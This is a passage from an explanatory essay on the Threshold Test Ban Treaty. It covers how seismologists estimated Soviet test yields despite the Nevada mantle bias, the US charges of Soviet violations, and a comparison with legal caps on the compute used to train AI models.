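# Measuring the size of a banned event: Soviet test yields, the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment and the FLOP of an AI training run

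## The 150-kiloton limit and what it means to cap the size of an event

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Both countries observed the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, and for much of that time the US government accused the Soviet Union of testing above the limit. The dispute was about how big the Soviet explosions were, not whether or where they had happened. Lawmakers who want to limit the computation used to train an AI model now face a similar problem.

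In an underground test, engineers place a nuclear device in a drilled shaft or tunnel, often hundreds of metres below the surface, then seal the opening and set the device off. Testing had moved underground because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The yield of a test is the energy the explosion releases, and weapon designers state it in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, set by convention at 4.184 trillion joules. *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a memoir by Ifft, the deputy head of the US delegation that negotiated the agreement, gives yields of about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb and about 21 for the Nagasaki bomb. The 150-kiloton limit was therefore about ten times the Hiroshima yield. It was still far below the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, which was about 50,000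 kilotons according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

Article I of the agreement, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), committed each country "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any underground weapon test above 150 kilotons at any place under its jurisdiction or control, beginning on 31 March 1976. It also required both countries to keep the number of tests to a minimum, without setting a number, and to continue negotiating towards an end to all underground testing.

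The treaty's five articles define neither "test" nor "yield", which left unclear how the limit applied to devices fired together. In early 1974, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* reminded Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the United States had several times fired a number of tests at once. Two 100-kiloton devices fired together may look from abroad like one large explosion. The verification protocol of 1990 added a rule for such groups.

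### How the number came to be 150

Officials in Washington first thought of the threshold as a limit on the seismic signal. Lodal described a ban on tests above a set seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of an explosion's seismic waves. Such a limit caps what a foreign seismometer records. Lodal and the State Department's counselor, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, warned in March 1974, in a second *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, that it would also reward a country for muffling its tests, for instance by firing them in a large cavity. Under a limit in kilotons, muffling an oversized test does not make it legal, but the other side has to estimate the yield from the signal. Nixon accepted a yield limit on two conditions, which Kissinger (1974) passed on to the agencies that June in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*. The Soviets would have to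 supply adequate geological information and keep their weapon tests to specified sites.

US officials also disagreed about where to set the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended 75 kilotons. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission favored a threshold at magnitude 5.8, with a temporary allowance of five tests a year above it (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, 1974). Nixon's June directive required a limit of at least 100 kilotons. The delegation in Moscow split along the same lines. Ifft recalls that when the chief negotiator, Ambassador Walter Stoessel, asked each member for a number, the State Department and arms control officials gave lower numbers than the Defense officials.

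The Soviet ministry that built the bombs and the Ministry of Defence wanted a sliding scale that allowed roughly one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The Americans would not discuss it. Soviet diplomats also saw that the scale would need stricter monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept, and that a limit that allowed megaton explosions would be hard to defend. The delegations left the number blank when they drafted the treaty.

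At the summit Nixon first proposed 100 kilotons. Citing Raymond Garthoff's history of détente, van der Vink and Paine write that Kissinger raised the figure before the Soviets had replied, because he had learned overnight that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the session with Brezhnev records Kissinger saying that the American side had proposed 150. Brezhnev accepted it in his next long reply, calling it "a big concession on our part".

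William Hyland, a Kissinger aide who was in the room, told the story differently ten years later. At a US embassy reception in March 1984, he told one of the Soviet negotiators that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had settled on 200, and that Nixon then pressed for 150 at Kissinger's urging. In this version, Brezhnev withdrew to another room with two colleagues before agreeing, and Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until one of them told him to sit down. The American record of the session shows no recess, though Brezhnev mentions a brief consultation just beforehand. It is unclear whether Kissinger was pushing the number up or down. The June directive, with its floor of 100, fits Garthoff's version slightly better but doesn't rule out Hyland's. Nobody in either version picks 150 because seismologists could measure it.

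Van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification most likely did not determine the choice of limit, since stations outside the testing country could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons. They wrote as supporters of a complete test ban, but the White House papers also indicate that monitoring capability alone would have allowed a much lower limit. Lodal had told Kissinger that the United States could verify a threshold of magnitude 4.5 with high confidence, which corresponds to between 5 and 50 kilotons, depending on the rock. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt also considered a threshold of magnitude 5.75, which they equated with about 140 kilotons in hard rock, and predicted that it would be "an international laughing matter" unless the parties committed themselves to lowering it. They still advised Kissinger to propose either that level or none until the agencies in Washington had agreed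 among themselves.

The 150-kiloton limit spared the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could no longer hold large tests in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where American officials believed it had tested up to about 3,000 kilotons. The limit's late starting date also helped the American programme. Nixon ordered the agencies to plan to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976. Van der Vink and Paine quote the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who testified in 1987 that high-yield tests just before the deadline had supplied enough data to certify the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles.

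Lodal had earlier judged that a threshold ban would be "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". Ifft thinks the limit was a real constraint, and counts at least 24 Soviet tests and at least a dozen American ones above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. Those counts show that the treaty stopped a kind of test both countries had been conducting. But they include tests that the two sides hurried to finish before the deadline, so they probably overstate what either gave up.

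### Checking from outside

Each country was to check the other by "national technical means", a diplomatic term for whatever monitoring it could do without entering the other's territory. Here that meant mainly seismometers. Neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's monitoring, and each had to answer the other's questions.

A protocol to the treaty was supposed to make the seismic readings interpretable. Each country would declare its test sites and hold all its weapon tests there. It would describe their geology, including, according to Ifft, the depth of the water table, the porosity of the rock and the speed of seismic waves through it. For each geologically distinct testing area, it would also disclose the date, position, depth and yield of two tests, with yields as close to 150 kilotons as possible and never below 15. The other side could then calibrate its readings for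 that area by matching the disclosed yields to the signals it had recorded from those explosions. In a second conversation at the summit, also recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told Gromyko that away from the declared sites yields could vary "by a factor of two to three".

The two governments were to exchange these data when they exchanged their instruments of ratification, but ratification stalled. The treaty did not cover explosions for civil purposes such as digging canals, and Kissinger told Gromyko that the United States would not ratify it until a second agreement covered them. Brezhnev and Gerald Ford signed that agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, on 28 May 1976, with the same 150-kiloton cap on any individual explosion. Jimmy Carter, who preferred to seek a ban on all tests, then withdrew both treaties from the Senate, and the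 Reagan administration wanted new verification rules before it would go further. The two governments did not exchange the calibration data until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

Ifft calls it "bizarre" that both countries kept to the limit without exchanging the data that everyone had agreed was essential for monitoring it. American analysts had to convert seismic signals from Soviet tests into kilotons with a formula based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where the hot rock below weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does. Van der Vink and Paine count about 278 Soviet underground explosions between the limit's starting date and ratification.

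The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered seismic monitoring good enough even with a factor-of-two uncertainty, which in present usage means that 95 percent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. They reasoned that monitors would notice a sustained Soviet programme of tests above the limit, and that a single large test that escaped accurate measurement would bring little military gain. This standard is sensible for catching sustained cheating but much less useful for deciding whether one particular explosion broke the treaty.

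### Slight, unintended breaches

Even the country carrying out a test could not be sure of staying under the limit. Designers calculate a planned yield, which the American documents call the design yield. The actual yield, the energy the explosion releases, can be higher or lower. If a laboratory designs every test for exactly 150 kilotons and its predictions are too high as often as they are too low, half of its tests will unintentionally exceed the limit.

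The American negotiators had authority from the start to accept up to two "unintended and slight breaches" a year, and in October 1974 Stoessel reached an oral understanding with the Soviets on what the phrase meant. Iklé learned of it only in 1976. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* (1976), he called the understanding "too loose", warned of serious difficulties in monitoring compliance, and asked for tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them.

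In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft informed the agencies of the decision that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They would be a cause for concern, and either country could ask for consultations about them. Stoessel was not to commit the United States to any particular size of permissible breach. Scowcroft also wrote that the United States would "draw no distinction" between actual and design yield in reading the treaty, and would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons. Two years earlier Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected the Soviets to test right up to the threshold and the Americans to stay cautiously below it, but by 1976 American policy was also to test up to the threshold.

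The understanding covered the tester's error in predicting a yield but not the observer's error in estimating it. If an American seismologist put a Soviet test at 180 kilotons, the explosion could have been a legal one that appeared too large, an accidental overshoot within the yearly allowance, or a deliberate breach. The estimate alone was not enough to tell which, because the parties had not agreed how large a "slight" breach could be or how much measurement error to allow.

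### A cap on computation

A training run is the process that produces an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot. Software feeds the model text or other data, compares its output with a target, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. The software repeats this many times, which for the largest models takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. The chips do this work as arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the model, counted under a stated rule.

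FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, measured in operations per second. If 10,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, run for 100 days at 40 percent of that maximum, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in half the time. The 40 percent is the utilisation, which anyone who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to estimate. A cap on FLOP, like a cap on yield, limits the total, however fast it builds up.

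A law might cap that total because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because a developer can calculate the figure before the model is finished. The European Union's AI Act already attaches duties to models trained with more than a set amount. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. Yield had a similar weakness. Van der Vink and Paine point out that more accurate missiles made high-yield tests less strategically important while the treaty was unratified. The larger difference is physical, since a nuclear explosion ends almost at once and registers on seismometers on other continents, while a training run can stop and resume, or continue from an earlier model, and sends no comparable signal abroad.

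Anyone who limits test yields or training compute has to define whether the limit applies to one device or several fired together, and to one training run or all the runs that contributed to a model. Outsiders need a way to measure the total without just taking the other side's word for it. Because an event can turn out larger than planned and measurements can be wrong, the rules also have to say how large an excess counts as a breach.

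## Estimating yield from seismic waves recorded abroad

To estimate the yield of a Soviet test, American seismologists measured its seismic waves at many stations outside the Soviet Union and averaged the readings into a magnitude. They then converted the magnitude into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. By the 1980s they could determine the magnitude very precisely, but the conversion was much less reliable because almost all the explosions of known yield had taken place in other countries.

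### From ground motion to magnitude

P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound waves do in air. They reach a station first, and even small explosions produce P waves that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away, so seismologists relied on them most. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, gives the formula for the P-wave magnitude, mb:

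mb = log(A/T) + B

A is the largest peak-to-trough movement of the ground in the first few seconds of the P wave, in nanometres, corrected for the instrument's magnification. T is the length of that wave cycle in seconds, typically between 0.5 and 1.5. B corrects for how much the wave weakens with distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as large adds one unit of magnitude.

A single station gives a poor estimate. Different stations' readings of the same explosion typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, because structures in the Earth focus the waves towards some places and away from others, and because the rock under a station can amplify them. But each station's readings for a given test site tend to be consistently high or low, so analysts can correct for that. Marshall, Lilwall and Farthing (1990), in *Estimates of the Teleseismic Magnitudes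 of Some Early Nevada Test Site Explosions*, treat each reading as the sum of the explosion's size, a fixed term for the station and a random error, then solve for the sizes and station terms together. Some of their station terms for Nevada tests exceed half a unit. Adding 0.1 to every explosion's size and subtracting 0.1 from every station term would fit the readings equally well, so the analyst has to set the overall level, for instance by requiring the station terms to add up to zero.

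According to the Office of Technology Assessment, station corrections reduce the standard deviation to between 0.1 and 0.15 magnitude units, and averaging across stations reduces the error further. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) used data from 80 to 100 stations for the larger tests at Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh test site where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976. The standard error of the average was between 0.015 and 0.03 units, or less than 20 percent in yield at 95 percent confidence.

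The choice of stations can still distort the average. When an explosion is small, stations where the signal is weak record nothing, so the average of the rest is too high unless the calculation allows for the missing ones. The average can also shift as stations open and close over the years. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) found that magnitudes from a fixed network of stations fitted the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well.

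### From magnitude to kilotons

The general form of the conversion is

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

where M is a magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are now constants that analysts fit to past explosions. The bias correction allows for differences in how well waves travel from different test sites. The US government classified the values it used, but Sykes published a relation for the south-western part of Shagan River:

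mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

Sykes derived the line from explosions of announced yield in other parts of the world, all in hard rock or below the water table, after adjusting their magnitudes for the difference in P-wave absorption between each site and Shagan River. The line changed little when Sykes added yields that Soviet scientists had published in 1989.

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a test at Shagan River at the legal limit of 150 kilotons should have a magnitude of about 6.20. Suppose an analyst uses a curve 0.35 units lower, mb = 4.13 + 0.79 log Y, to convert this magnitude to a yield. Tests in similar rock in Nevada would give roughly this curve. The logarithm of the estimated yield is then 2.176 + 0.35/0.79, or 2.619, so the estimate is about 416 kilotons, nearly three times the limit.

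The error is this large because magnitude rises slowly with yield. Doubling the yield adds only about 0.24 magnitude units, so an error of 0.1 units changes the yield estimate by about a third.

The original American curve, fitted to US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, was one of the lower ones. The early formulas were based on the assumption that explosions in granite followed the same line everywhere. The Saharan tests could not reveal the error because the mantle, the layer of rock beneath the Earth's crust, probably absorbs P waves under the French site in Algeria much as it does under Nevada.

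In 1965 the United States fired Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion, at the bottom of a 700-metre shaft on Amchitka Island, Alaska. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Long Shot Nuclear Test Site, Alaska* says it belonged to a series of tests meant to calibrate the equipment for monitoring the Soviet programme. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada-based formula turned Longshot's P-wave magnitude into a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the true figure. With the slope in Sykes's relation, that is an error of about 0.45 magnitude units. Nine years before the treaty, the United States therefore had evidence from one of its own tests that the formula could badly overstate a yield, but it could not work out from a single explosion in the Aleutian Islands how large the correction for Kazakhstan should be.

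### Hot rock under Nevada

The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more of a passing wave's energy. A P wave from a Nevada test passes down through this layer on its way to a distant station, while one from Kazakhstan starts out through cooler rock and loses much less energy. For explosions of equal yield in similar rock, the difference is 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, so the P waves from Kazakhstan are about twice as large.

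Much of the evidence for this comes from measurements unrelated to nuclear tests. Geophysicists measured unusually high heat flow through the ground across most of the western United States, and the electrical conductivity of the rock below also indicated high temperatures. Seismic waves travel more slowly through hot rock. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the speed of P waves just below the crust as 7.9 kilometres per second at the Nevada site and 8.2 to 8.3 at the Soviet sites.

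Seismologists also found that S waves, which shake rock from side to side and are very sensitive to its temperature, weaken strongly as they cross the hot layer under Nevada. Both P and S waves lose much of their high-frequency energy there, whether they are leaving Nevada or arriving from elsewhere. American bomb designs and burial methods cannot affect waves from distant earthquakes, so the loss must occur in the rock.

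The most direct evidence on the size of the bias came from comparing P waves with surface waves from the same explosions. Surface waves largely avoid the hot layer, so they can act as a reference. Evernden and Marsh took 33 Soviet tests with carefully measured magnitudes and calculated the yield of each twice, from its surface waves and from its P waves using the Nevada curve. The P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. The ratio was about the same for large and small tests, as expected if the P-wave magnitudes were all too high by the same amount.

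It was harder to agree on the size of the correction. The analysis of P-wave frequencies gave 0.35 magnitude units for the Kazakh site, with a possible error of 0.1. Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45, which they got from both the surface-wave comparison and P-wave travel times, since hot rock slows waves as well as weakening them. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the US government averaged the results of several researchers. The government's panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction than the one in use, which in 1977 was only about half what the seismic data suggested.

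Part of the disagreement probably came from the choice of Nevada curve. Sykes puts the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units for explosions in the same kind of rock, but at 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because most American tests took place in softer rock than the Soviet ones. A correction is valid only for the curve it is meant for. On Evernden and Marsh's Nevada curve, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to between 600 and 700 kilotons, well above the 416 of the worked example, and a correction of about 0.5 brings the estimate down to 150.

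The rock around an explosion can affect its measured magnitude more than the path the waves travel. Marshall and colleagues fitted a line to 20 Nevada explosions in dry rock above the water table and got mb = 3.45 + 0.91 log Y. At 20 kilotons this gives a magnitude of about 4.6, compared with 5.5 from Sykes's relation for Shagan River. The hot mantle accounts for less than half of that gap. Most of the rest presumably arises because dry, porous rock turns less of the explosion's energy into seismic waves.

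### Surface waves and stored stress

The surface waves in these comparisons are mainly Rayleigh waves, which roll along the ground and fade quickly with depth. Seismologists measure them at a period of about 20 seconds and calculate a surface-wave magnitude, Ms, with a formula of the same form as the one for mb. Because the waves stay near the surface, a single relation between Ms and yield should hold for hard rock anywhere in the world.

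Published relations agree well near the treaty limit of 150 kilotons. Sykes uses Ms = 2.16 + 0.97 log Y. *A Physical Basis for Ms-Yield Scaling in Hard Rock*, a later compilation of 72 tests in hard rock, gives Ms = 2.50 + 0.80 log Y. At the limit, these give magnitudes of 4.27 and 4.24, and the choice between them changes the estimated yield by less than a tenth. They diverge for smaller tests.

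Surface waves have a separate problem called tectonic release. Most rock is under some stress from slow movements of the Earth's crust. When an underground explosion shatters the rock around it, the surrounding rock shifts and releases stored stress, much like a small earthquake. The surface waves from this shift mix with those from the explosion and can make the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, too high or too low.

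The released stress also produces Love waves, which shake the ground horizontally, across their direction of travel. An explosion in uniform, unstressed rock would produce almost none, so their strength indicates how much stress the test released. Lynn Sykes used the ratio of Love to Rayleigh waves to correct Ms, but only where that ratio was below 0.6. At Shagan River the released stress tended to weaken the Rayleigh waves, so the correction raised the estimated yield. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), Sykes and Ines Cifuentes had avoided most of this difficulty by choosing tests with little or no stress release. They used their surface-wave yields for those tests to calibrate the P-wave relation for the site, and confirmed a large bias between Nevada and Central Asia.

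A more thorough approach replaces Ms with the seismic moment, a measure of the forces at the source that would produce the recorded waves. The analyst models the explosion and the stress release as separate sources and keeps only the explosion's part of the moment.

Besides stress release, an explosion's depth may have affected its surface waves. Howe and colleagues found that shallow explosions push harder vertically than horizontally, which changes the surface waves they produce, so two tests of equal yield at different depths can have different Ms. The journal version of their work, *Vertical force scaling in seismic source models of underground nuclear explosions*, covers 71 tests at the same Kazakh site between 1977 and 1989. An older paper, *Seismic magnitudes of underground nuclear explosions*, estimated that surface waves could give yields at uncalibrated sites with average errors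 of about 20 percent. But the depth effect makes Ms a weak guide to the yield of a single test. It weakens the case for the P-wave bias less, because that case rests on many tests and on several kinds of evidence besides surface waves.

### Lg waves

Lg waves are trapped in the Earth's crust and can travel up to about 5,000 kilometres across continents. They die out quickly under oceans, where the crust is thin. Since they do not pass through the upper mantle, its temperature hardly affects them. They also spread fairly evenly in all directions, so a seismologist can get a reliable magnitude from one good site instead of a worldwide network.

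Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River*, measured Lg waves from Shagan River at two groups of seismometers more than 4,000 kilometres away, one in Norway and one in West Germany. They averaged each signal over time, a range of frequencies and up to 42 instruments. For strong signals, the Norwegian average was precise to better than 0.01 magnitude units. Among the 35 tests with the best data, the differences between the Norwegian and West German results had a scatter of only about 0.03 units.

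Using Lg as a steady reference, Ringdal and Marshall found that the P-wave bias varied within Shagan River itself. Relative to Lg, P-wave magnitudes were about 0.15 units higher for tests in the south-west than for tests in the north-east, though the whole area is only about 30 kilometres across. Sykes found nearly the same difference. Applying Sykes's south-western curve to a 150-kiloton test in the north-east would give a yield of about 98 kilotons.

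Lg waves show very well which of two tests was larger, but converting their magnitudes to kilotons requires at least one known yield. Ringdal and Marshall had only one they could use, from a shallow explosion that the Soviet Union set off at Shagan River on 15 January 1965 to dig a reservoir. Soviet publications gave the size of the crater and a rule relating crater size to yield. Under the rule, one kiloton makes a crater with a radius of 51 metres, and the radius grows as the yield to the power 1/3.4. The reservoir crater's radius was 204 metres, four times as large, so the yield was 4 to the power 3.4, or 111 kilotons.

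That explosion was a poor standard. It had blown a hole in the ground, unlike the sealed tests that Ringdal and Marshall wanted to measure, so they had to add 0.13 units to its P-wave magnitude. Neither of their two groups of instruments had recorded its Lg waves, so they estimated the Lg magnitude from other data. They noted that if the true yield was 10 percent higher than 111 kilotons, every yield they calculated for the site should also rise by 10 percent. Still, their results agreed to within about 15 percent with those of Sykes, who had carried over yields from other parts of the world instead of relying on the 1965 explosion. This agreement is good evidence that neither calibration was far wrong.

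At 4,000 kilometres, Lg waves from tests below roughly 30 to 40 kilotons were too weak to measure reliably. Sykes, citing Hansen, Ringdal and Richards (1990), thought that good stations inside the Soviet Union could extend the method down to about one kiloton.

### Random and systematic error

Using more stations reduces random error, which varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, but not systematic error, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. In the worked example, readings from a hundred stations, converted to yields with the wrong curve, would cluster closely around 416 kilotons.

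The factor-of-two uncertainty that American officials quoted for Soviet tests included both kinds. Most errors are much smaller than that. If the true yield is 150 kilotons, more than half of the estimates fall between 118 and 190, and only one in 40 reaches 300. The range extends further above 150 than below it because the errors are symmetrical in seismic magnitude, and therefore in the logarithm of the yield.

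Seismologists can reduce the random part by combining methods whose errors are independent. Suppose that each method has an uncertainty factor K and that an analyst averages Z of them. Averaging divides the spread in the logarithm of the yield by the square root of Z, so the combined factor F, as van der Vink and Paine give it, is

F = exp(ln K / √Z)

Each added method reduces F by less than the one before. For K = 2, the exponent is ln K = 0.693 with one method, 0.490 with two and 0.400 with three, so F falls from 2 to about 1.6 and then to about 1.5.

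The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, tried this on Nevada tests, whose true yields it knew. The table lists the uncertainty factors reported by the Office of Technology Assessment, and its last column applies each one to a 150-kiloton test.

| Method | Uncertainty factor in Nevada | Range of 95 percent of estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P waves (mb) | 1.45 | 103 to 218 kilotons |
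| Lg waves | 1.74 | 86 to 261 kilotons |
| Seismic moment | 2.13 | 70 to 320 kilotons |
| All three combined | 1.33 | 113 to 200 kilotons |

The agency gave more weight to the better of the three methods. If their errors are independent, the standard rule for such a weighted average predicts a combined factor of 1.33, the same as the reported figure. But the errors may not be independent. A pocket of soft rock around the device, for example, could weaken all three kinds of wave at once, and averaging would not remove that error. The Nevada data suggested that such shared errors were small there.

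P waves also gave the most accurate estimates in Nevada, where analysts had a curve made for the site. In Kazakhstan, the estimates also depended on the uncertain bias correction, and most seismologists expected the combined method to reduce the uncertainty only to a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for tests near 150 kilotons. If the random and systematic parts of that uncertainty are independent, the systematic part alone is a factor of about 1.4, slightly more than the difference in yield between bias corrections of 0.35 and 0.45.

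Calibration removes most of this systematic part, leaving mostly random error. Analysts compare other tests with one of known yield from the same area, so the effects of the path through the mantle and of each station cancel out. They no longer need to know how hot the rock is under Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a calibrated Kazakh site to give the same uncertainty factor of 1.3 as Nevada. Soviet seismologists told their American colleagues that they already achieved 1.2 there.

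The known yield is itself slightly uncertain. Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris, the standard specialists used to judge other methods, has an error of about 10 percent. The two countries may also have counted slightly different amounts of energy, because a yield includes only the energy released promptly and there was no agreed definition of "promptly".

A calibration is also valid only where the geology stays the same, and the differences within Shagan River showed how small such an area can be. While analysts treated the site as uniform, its geological variation looked like random scatter in the P-wave magnitudes. Once they had mapped the variation, they could correct for it as a systematic error. The uncertainty would be larger for a test outside the calibrated areas.

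A country planning to cheat with an oversized test cannot rely on random error, which is as likely to make the explosion look larger as smaller. It could exploit a systematic error that made its tests look small, if the other side had not noticed. The Nevada bias instead made lawful Soviet tests look too large. To measure this bias directly, the United States needed the true yield of at least one explosion in Kazakhstan, which it could get only from Soviet declarations or from instruments at the test site.

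## The charge that Soviet tests broke the limit

On 23 January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with seven arms control commitments. The report found that the Soviet Union was violating the ban on biological weapons, had "almost certainly" violated the treaty on missile defences, and was "likely to have violated" the 150-kiloton limit. In the accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984), officials called the evidence on testing "ambiguous" and admitted that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, but they still found that "a number of tests" were a likely violation of Soviet legal obligations. The Senate had not approved the testing treaty, but neither government had announced that it would not ratify, so international law still required both to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

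The administration repeated the charge for more than four years. It reaffirmed the finding in February 1985, in a report reproduced by the American Presidency Project, and again that December. By early 1987 the government was reviewing its methods for estimating Soviet yields. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan wrote that the finding stood "at present, with our existing knowledge of this complex topic", and ordered further studies of seismic and non-seismic methods. He asked for preliminary results by 17 April. The public report of March 1987 (Reagan Library 1987) repeated the December 1985 wording before those results were due.

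The finding was based partly on American estimates that put some Soviet tests above 150 kilotons. Officials also said the estimates were so uncertain that the Soviet Union could test well above the limit without being caught, and that it would gain a military advantage by doing so. Seismologists and supporters of a test ban disputed all of these claims.

### Readings above 150 kilotons

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American seismic network for monitoring test bans, began reporting Soviet yields significantly above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in spring 1976. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Carter administration protested privately and the Soviet government strongly rejected the complaint.

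In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for the Nevada bias. But the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

If the right correction is 0.35 magnitude units and analysts apply only half of it, the corrected magnitude is still 0.175 units too high. With the slope of 0.79 in Sykes's relation for Shagan River, this error multiplies every yield estimate by 10 to the power 0.175/0.79, or about 1.67. A lawful 150-kiloton test would then be estimated at 250 kilotons, and the Soviet Union would have to keep its tests below about 90 kilotons for them to appear legal. The panel's choice made sense for an alarm, where a missed violation is worse than a false one, but it made the estimates poor evidence for a public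 accusation.

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the correction went too far. In its account, the government reacted to the first high readings in 1976 by ceasing to publish Soviet yields, and then looked for a scientific reason to doubt the estimates. In 1977 the Carter White House ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt a new method, which roughly halved the estimates and brought tests previously estimated at about 300 kilotons into compliance. The paper quoted Harold Agnew, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who complained that "we have normalized our criteria" to keep Soviet tests within the limit.

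Carter had a motive for the correction, because he wanted a complete test ban and a public quarrel over Soviet cheating would have made one harder to get. But that does not show that the correction was wrong. The Longshot explosion in Alaska had revealed the problem in 1965, long before Carter took office. If the government had only wanted to clear the Soviet Union, it would have had little reason to stop at half the correction its seismologists could justify. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the government increased the correction several times in the following decade, which included most of Reagan's presidency, as new evidence came in.

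On 14 September 1980, the Soviet Union set off a large explosion in Kazakhstan, and estimates of its yield differed widely. The White House's Special Coordination Committee met about it the next day, and the State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* lists the file as "USSR High-Yield Nuclear Test". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* cites congressional sources who said that some measurements put the yield at around 700 kilotons. Satellite photographs showed that Soviet technicians had parked their measurement vans about twice as far from the explosion as usual, and that the ground had cracked and sunk more than after earlier tests. The United States protested privately.

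Sykes and colleagues put the same explosion at 150 kilotons. The higher figure may have come from an uncorrected Nevada curve. The one that Evernden and Marsh used gives 600 to 700 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test at Shagan River. Nobody disputed that Soviet tests had become larger. The vans and the cracks suggest that this test was larger than earlier ones, but they are weaker evidence that it exceeded the limit.

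### The rise in yields after 1978

The Heritage Foundation based its best argument on this increase. The largest tests at Shagan River had roughly doubled in yield around 1978. Waves from two tests at the same site pass through much the same rock, so analysts can compare the two yields even if they have the bias wrong. If the earlier tests were at 150 kilotons, the foundation reasoned, the later ones must have been at 300. If the later ones were at 150, the Soviet Union had tested for more than two years at no more than half the yield the treaty allowed, which "strains credulity".

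The argument depends on a guess about Soviet behaviour, and there are other explanations. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Kazakh site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. Some seismologists suspected that the Soviet Union had moved its largest tests there from the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. The argument also depends on Shagan River being more uniform than it is. Ringdal and Marshall found a difference within the site that would raise the apparent yield by about half if tests moved from the north-east to the south-west. This could explain part of a doubling but not all of it.

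In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, Sykes and Cifuentes measured the larger weapon tests from 1976 to 1982 and found that the seven largest had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons. The wrong bias correction would have moved all seven estimates up or down together, so their similarity does not depend on it. This similarity suggests that Soviet designers were keeping to a maximum yield, though repeated tests of a single design might also produce similar yields. It does not show what the maximum was. The figure of 150 kilotons came from surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects.

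The Office of Technology Assessment later published calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The last column below shows their P-wave yields with only half of the 0.35-unit correction.

| Date | Yield from P waves, full correction | Average with surface waves, where measured | Yield from P waves, half correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
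| 23 June 1979 | 152 kilotons | 149 kilotons | 253 kilotons |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | not measured | 250 |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 | 293 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | not measured | 263 |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | not measured | 233 |
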